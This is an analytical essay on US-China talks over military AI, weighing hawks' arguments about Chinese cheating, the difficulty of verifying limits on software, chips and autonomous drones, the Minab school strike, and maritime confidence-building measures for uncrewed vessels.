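Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, make the hawks' case most bluntly. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they write that China favours AI arms control in part "because Beijing intends to cheat". They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War.

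Those precedents show that states sometimes cheat, but they are weak evidence of what China intends. The Soviet record is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, although Russia later built a missile that broke the treaty.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments "poor", but does not list the broken commitments. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. These criticisms are harder to attribute to a dislike of diplomacy, because McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier been the State Department's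 lead expert on arms control with Russia.

In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation predicted after the Beijing summit that China "will continue to hack into U.S. infrastructure". He found it ironic that Beijing asks both sides to "honor our words" while it steals intellectual property and Chinese buyers smuggle American chips. Harding was writing about the whole U.S.-China relationship and did not discuss AI talks.

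The best evidence for these doubts is the cyber agreement of September 2015, which even Stokes and Remler count as part of a poor record. Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The next year, the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement and soon after the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, so Xi's promise can explain only part of it. The lull did not last, and in December 2018 the department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies for China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general said the campaign broke China's promise.

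Hawks can fairly say the agreement failed within about three years. Arms controllers can reply that Beijing made the promise under threat of sanctions and that hacking stayed lower for a while. Either way, the promise seems to have been about as reliable as Washington's ability to catch and punish violations. McGuire similarly thinks China will comply when it fears detection and reprisal.

Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears, because the 2015 agreement covered only commercial theft and neither government had promised to stop spying on the other. In late 2024 American officials said that this group, which they linked to the Chinese state, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies and collected call records. The intrusion was very serious, though Beijing denied any part in it. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and that Dodge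 and Hochberg's paper recounts, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to automate most of an attack on about thirty organisations, and got into roughly four. Both cases show how aggressively China spies, but not that it broke a deal.

Unanswered crisis calls are a bigger problem for the arms controllers, because crisis communication is most of what they hope to get. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the few times Americans had used it.

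In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren reply with the example of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They take it as evidence that talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. But China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Because the meetings stopped while tension was high, the example is encouraging for patient work on definitions and procedures in calm periods, but much less so for a channel that officials would need within minutes of an accident.

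### Talks as a route to technology

McGuire thinks Beijing sees AI dialogues as "an opportunity to increase its access to technology", and the Chinese demands in Geneva support that view. Witnesses made a related complaint at a June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, saying that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). But such theft can happen with or without negotiations.

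McGuire would accept a dialogue limited to safety, with chips off the agenda, as long as Washington tightened export controls at the same time. American officials refused to bargain over chips in Geneva and gave up little by attending. Talks would be riskier if a president eager for a successful summit offered concessions on chips to get one.

Beijing has the opposite suspicion. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. McGuire's plan to use "maximum pressure" to make China negotiate would do little to reassure Beijing.

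### Open societies and the American lead

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a treaty would constrain the United States more than China. They expect "any regulations will be obeyed, more or less, in the United States", because courts enforce them, while Communist Party officials will make sure nobody obeys them in China. This is probably the hawks' best argument against binding limits. An American programme that secretly broke a treaty would have to get past lawyers, congressional committees and possible whistleblowers, while a Chinese one would face far less scrutiny.

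Stokes and Remler argue that Washington already has a published policy on military AI, so American diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without constraining US forces. That works for rules the United States would follow anyway, but not for a new ban on a weapon the Pentagon wants, because the United States would probably comply while Chinese compliance would depend on verification. Dodge and Hochberg think verification is impossible. Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing their longest passage on verification, according to a note at the end of the paper.

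The hawks also fear that limits would make America lose its lead. Dodge and Hochberg write that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to keep it. Writing before the Beijing summit, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and thought much tighter export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries and comply with them.

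That fear is a reason to oppose a cap on AI development, but not a hotline or a rule on approving attacks.

McGuire's plan for reaching an agreement also has a weakness. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If that is right, a wider American lead could make Beijing more determined to catch up.

McGuire points out that Soviet-American nuclear talks produced nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within nine months. China's leaders have had no comparable scare. But American and Soviet negotiators had been arguing over a test ban since 1958, so they had earlier work to build on when the crisis changed their leaders' minds. McGuire grants that a dialogue now could lay the foundation for later negotiations.

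McGuire disagrees most sharply with CNAS's Stokes and Remler about what is achievable. Stokes and Remler call military AI "the most tractable issue" between the two countries. McGuire considers nuclear weapons "a class of one", because he sees no other military capability where both governments would give up the advantages of AI. They are partly discussing different kinds of agreement. Stokes and Remler mostly want shared procedures and norms, which don't require either country to give up a capability, while McGuire is judging the prospects for real constraints. He is probably right about constraints, at least for now. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also identifies the use of AI in the nuclear domain as the area where agreement may be easiest.

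### Technical exchange without negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander take the middle position that the governments should talk but not negotiate. They propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to explain how they test AI models before release, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and fix what they find. They would discuss subjects including AI-assisted hacking, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither side would make a concession in return for another. Red lines might come later, once the exchanges had built some trust.

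They would also leave out export controls, Chinese access to the best American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing its own models openly. They think safety talks should not become a way to hold back Chinese AI, as Yuyuan Tantian fears they will.

Exchanging testing methods avoids most of the hawks' objections, because nobody can cheat on an exchange that contains no promises, and it doesn't freeze anyone's lead. But a method that makes a civilian model more reliable might do the same for a targeting system, and Chinese defence experts complain that they struggle to test theirs. Yet in the 1960s American officials deliberately let Moscow know about the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because safer Soviet weapons were good for Americans too. Whether sharing AI testing methods would also make Chinese weapons safer, or would mainly make them more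 effective, depends on the method.

The proposal also leaves out most military AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues including "autonomous military escalation". MacCarthy and Schonander say this is more than the next phase of talks can deliver. That may be realistic, but the proposal would not help the two navies handle a collision between drone ships.

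### Slowing down AI itself

When people who run AI companies or write about the dangers of advanced AI discuss a deal with China, they are usually asking whether the two countries could develop the technology more slowly, for both civilian and military purposes.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace of AI development would be better but would need coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wanted more time, but thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He proposed instead to stop selling chips to China, so that the race would be mainly between companies like Anthropic and DeepMind, which he was confident could reach an agreement. He also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

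Thorbecke doubts company leaders who say China leaves them no choice but to race, because the strongest pressure on them since ChatGPT's release seems to have come from each other. That criticism is fair, but both pressures can be real. A company that fears its American rivals would still need some assurance about Chinese ones before it slowed down.

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, reaches the opposite conclusion to Amodei. He told The Wire China in May that the chip controls had failed and that the two governments should strike a safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. Salib also wants a deal, one that would slow development, but thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China's AI progress to get it.

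*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip that safety specialists made to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes hawkish analysts who share that worry and favour agreements with Beijing. They do not think the two countries have to become friends first, since Washington made arms control deals with the Soviet Union.

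Negotiating also has some support in Congress. In September, seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in developing it, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two still have plenty to discuss.

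A pause would also affect armed forces, because military systems increasingly use the same chips and models as civilian ones. McGuire warns that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control. An American negotiator who opened by proposing a pause would therefore face all of China's objections to arms control before reaching the easier question of who must approve an attack.

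## Could limits be verified, and what can be agreed without verification?

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Washington and Moscow could do much of this for nuclear missiles with satellites, which can photograph silos and submarines. They also used inspections and shared data from test flights, as BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* describes. Military AI is mostly software, which satellites can't photograph.

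Limits on autonomous attacks by armed drones would be hard to verify. The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and only the software differs. An inspector could ask to read the software, but armed forces would consider that far too intrusive. Even if they agreed and the inspector found nothing suspicious, they could upload a different version the next day. Civilian software causes a similar problem. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that an army can adapt a model built for logistics or surveillance to choose targets.

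### Why states refuse to show more

Letting inspectors see more would make limits easier to verify. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The first state keeps the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

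The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating. S is how much better the deal is than a breakdown, λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, where G is the benefit of success and k is the cost of trying. δ is the weight that states put on the future.

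More monitoring raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But it also exposes the monitored state's secrets, and at some point the watching state would do better to exploit them, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the deal. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating without exposing so much that the watching state would do better to break it.

Sometimes no such level exists. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

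Military AI looks bad on almost every factor in this theory. It closely resembles civilian software, and armies keep it alongside other secrets. One update might turn a whole fleet of remote-controlled drones into autonomous weapons, so λ is high. The model also assumes that everybody notices once a state has succeeded in arming. An autonomous mode could stay hidden until a war, so the formula is probably too optimistic here.

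China's attitude makes inspections harder still. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), Beijing tends to think that verification favours the stronger side and that trust has to come first.

### Four possible limits

| Limit | What an inspector could see | How a state could cheat | How much cheating would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Written procedures, but not the command system | Secretly automate the launch order | Potentially catastrophic, but few leaders would want to |
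| Ban on some autonomous weapons | Drones, bases and exercises, but not the software in use | Upload new software | A lot in a war between equals |
| Cap on computing power for training | Data centres, chips and power use | Hide chips or misreport their work | A lot for the most advanced AI, little for narrow military tools |
| Human decision before major operations | Almost nothing beforehand, perhaps records afterwards | Have an officer approve whatever the machine proposes | Little for starting a war, more for how armies fight it |

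Human control of nuclear launch is the hardest of these to inspect. Anyone who understood a launch system well enough to confirm that people control it would also know a lot about how to disrupt it. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a partly automated system that could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if nuclear explosions cut off the leadership. The outside world learned of it only after the Cold War.

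The Lima promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control can survive without inspectors because few leaders have much reason to cheat. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack, but it left the final launch decision to people. A government that feared such an attack might want to automate that decision too, and China has more reason for that fear than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. But automatic retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it, so a government would have little reason to build such a system in secret.

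### Checking attacks after the fact

Altmann accepts that nobody can rule out an autonomous mode in advance and proposes checking individual attacks afterward. The drone and its control station would each record every attack, including what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the time of each command. The owner would keep these recordings in a "black box".

A program would then compute a hash of each recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit and that nobody can use to reconstruct the recording. The hashes would go into a "glass box", which inspectors from a treaty organisation would read from time to time. Months later, when the recordings no longer mattered to the fighting, they would ask for some of the originals and compute the hashes again. If the codes matched, nobody had tampered with those recordings since the attack.

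This gets around the trade-off because the inspectors learn almost nothing until the information is out of date. Altmann also lists signs of cheating that would justify a closer look, such as reactions too fast for a human or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

The scheme has serious shortcomings for the United States and China, though. It can check only attacks that have already happened, so in peacetime it would reveal nothing about what either fleet could do on the first day of a war. In a war over Taiwan, proof of cheating could arrive after the fighting was over. Altmann says that researchers still need to make a systematic study of how a country could cheat. But the scheme could work without a treaty if a trusted intermediary held the hashes, and that may be its best use.

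### Chips and data centres

Researchers have put much more work into checking limits on computing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods:

- security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that show how much computing took place
- whistleblower programmes
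- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Inspectors would have to check that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing undeclared computing elsewhere. For example, they could rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer both sides trust, and use power meters to see whether the declared total matches the electricity used.

Without such tools, a visit to a data centre reveals little about the work done there. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical trace, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out.

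Inspections are nevertheless the most practical starting point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, although they take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips; seven include on-site inspectors, and only four include checks built into the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful because more access can often make up for missing technology. They are right technically, but Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse that access.

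Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in this kind of verification, but they expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Their methods also cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, such as training a leading civilian model. They acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. For example, a program that recognises ships and steers a drone into them could fall far below any cap.

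So the chip and data-centre methods apply mainly to civilian AI development, though they would also detect a very large military training run. Altmann's records apply to weapons. Intelligence and whistleblowers could help with both, without new technology. But an engineer who told foreigners about a secret Chinese weapons programme could face a death sentence for espionage, and an American could face years in prison. A programme known only to a few loyal people is also unlikely to leak.

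Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that verification does not have to be perfect as long as cheating is detectable and has serious enough consequences to deter governments. That standard is sensible for a cap on civilian training, where cheating requires a huge building full of chips, but it is much harder to meet when the violation is a software update.

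### What "involved" and "major" leave open

According to Bessent, the Shenzhen understanding requires a human to be involved before a major military operation. It also bars SI from being "autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. Neither "involved" nor "major" has a public definition.

Suppose Xi ordered a blockade of Taiwan and Chinese drones then chose their own targets for three weeks. On the loosest reading, China would have kept its commitment because a human was involved in launching the operation. The word "major" is equally vague. It might cover the sinking of a destroyer but not a cyberattack on a power grid or the loss of one patrol boat that starts a war.

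The loose version forbids so little that cheating on it would be almost pointless. Leaders will want to decide for themselves whether to start a war, with or without an agreement. A stricter version would need to specify who decides, what they must know and how long they have. It could borrow some wording from a UN draft on autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments in September to adopt. The draft treats human control as including oversight by a "responsible chain of command", which must be able to assess whether an attack is lawful.

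### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

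Most accounts say the error began with an old record that labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility. They disagree about what the software did with that record. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg also found that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand.

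*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a rival account from former officials, who said the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite photographs. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have found the school. Just Security also reports that officials thought an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely.

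CNN's sources add that officials ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight than Albergotti's, because it came out seven months later and drew on people involved in the internal review. But the two accounts are partly compatible, since analysts could have left a bad record in the database and Maven could then have passed it on too quickly for anyone to recheck it.

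The dispute hardly matters for the Shenzhen wording. Bloomberg describes a process in which humans made the decisions, and David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final call. A rule requiring human involvement would have permitted this strike. Records like Altmann's would have shown an authorised officer giving an order, so inspectors would have found no violation.

When a human makes the decision, a court or a commander can hold that person responsible, and the person has a chance to stop, but the information may still be wrong. American experts' stricter definition, under which operators must know enough about the target to be sure an attack is lawful, comes closer to addressing that failure, as would a duty to recheck any record above a certain age. An army's own lawyers could enforce such a duty, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon letting Chinese inspectors read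 its target files.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If these changes work, the expanded use of AI will have helped people make better decisions.

### What governments can do without inspectors

Governments often agree to limits that nobody checks. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

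An autonomous weapons ban without verification could leave a side that complied outmatched by one that cheated. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, by secretly running an enormous germ weapons programme for the rest of its existence.

Confidence-building measures carry much less of this risk. Lonergan judges the SI Dialogue and its incident channel by whether they make each side more transparent to the other. If China ignored the channel, the United States would lose a source of warning but keep all its weapons. The disadvantage is that a hotline does not stop either country from building ten thousand autonomous drones.

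The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is the most useful precedent. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles, and use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. They also promised advance notice of dangerous activities at sea, and their navies met regularly to review complaints.

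As a formal agreement, this was firmer than most confidence-building measures, but it didn't limit the number or type of ships. It needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether a gun was pointing at their ship. The navies kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement didn't prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988, Soviet vessels intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

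The newer rules do not fully cover uncrewed vessels. Washington and Beijing signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but Shugart, a retired US Navy captain, finds that its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum includes a rule against commanders shining lasers at people, but no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls.

### A collision at sea

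Imagine that an autonomous American patrol vessel and a Chinese one meet at night in the South China Sea. Without agreed measures, the encounter might go like this:

1. The American vessel's steering fails and it turns towards the Chinese one. The Chinese operators cannot tell whether the turn is a fault, an order or the start of an attack.
2. The vessels collide and the Americans lose contact with theirs. They suspect jamming or ramming. Beijing regards the area as its own and blames the intruder.
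3. Both navies send crewed warships to recover the wrecks. The 2014 memorandum bars each side from salvaging the other's military vessels without consent, but apparently not if they are uncrewed. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and kept it for five days.
4. The warships arrive before anyone has explained anything. In missile combat at sea, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, so each captain has a reason not to wait.

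With agreed markings, notice and a hotline, the same fault could play out differently:

1. Both navies have announced that uncrewed vessels will operate in the area, unarmed. Each vessel shows lights and sends a radio signal that identify it as uncrewed.
2. When the steering fails, the American vessel broadcasts an agreed signal that it is out of control. The Chinese vessel turns away, though perhaps too late.
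3. An American duty officer calls a named Chinese counterpart within minutes, gives the position and says the vessel is unarmed. They agree that each navy will recover its own wreck and keep its warships at a distance.
4. The Americans later hand over the vessel's log. If an intermediary already holds its hash, the Chinese can check that nobody has rewritten the log since the collision.

Shugart proposes adding the loss-of-control signal and the unarmed zones to existing maritime rules. A country could abuse the signal by ramming a ship on purpose and blaming a malfunction, but this trick would not work many times and would gain little.

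Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025) reports that the US and Chinese defence chiefs agreed in November 2025 to set up direct military channels. The two countries' leaders agreed on a crisis communication memorandum in September 2026. The separate AI incident channel is less developed. EconoTimes cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that the countries have no shared criteria for sending an alert, so one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

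### If nobody answers

Critics can object that all this fails when Beijing doesn't answer the hotline, as has happened before. Shugart's explanation strengthens the objection. Chinese officials tend to treat hotlines as a reward for good American behaviour, and they deliberately raise the sense of risk to discourage American operations near China. On that view, not answering is part of the policy, so a better hotline won't fix the problem.

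Even so, most of the second scenario does not depend on the hotline. Lights, advance notice and a distress signal reach the operators and captains on the spot, whatever officials in Beijing decide. The United States could adopt them alone by declaring that it will apply the 2014 rules to its own drones, although Shugart warns that moving first might make China more suspicious. The hotline matters most for keeping the warships apart afterwards, and the critics are right that Washington cannot count on it for that.

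Shugart concedes that exercises suggest such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. Both navies might then deliberately use drones to pressure each other, because a leader can lose a drone without having to avenge a crew.
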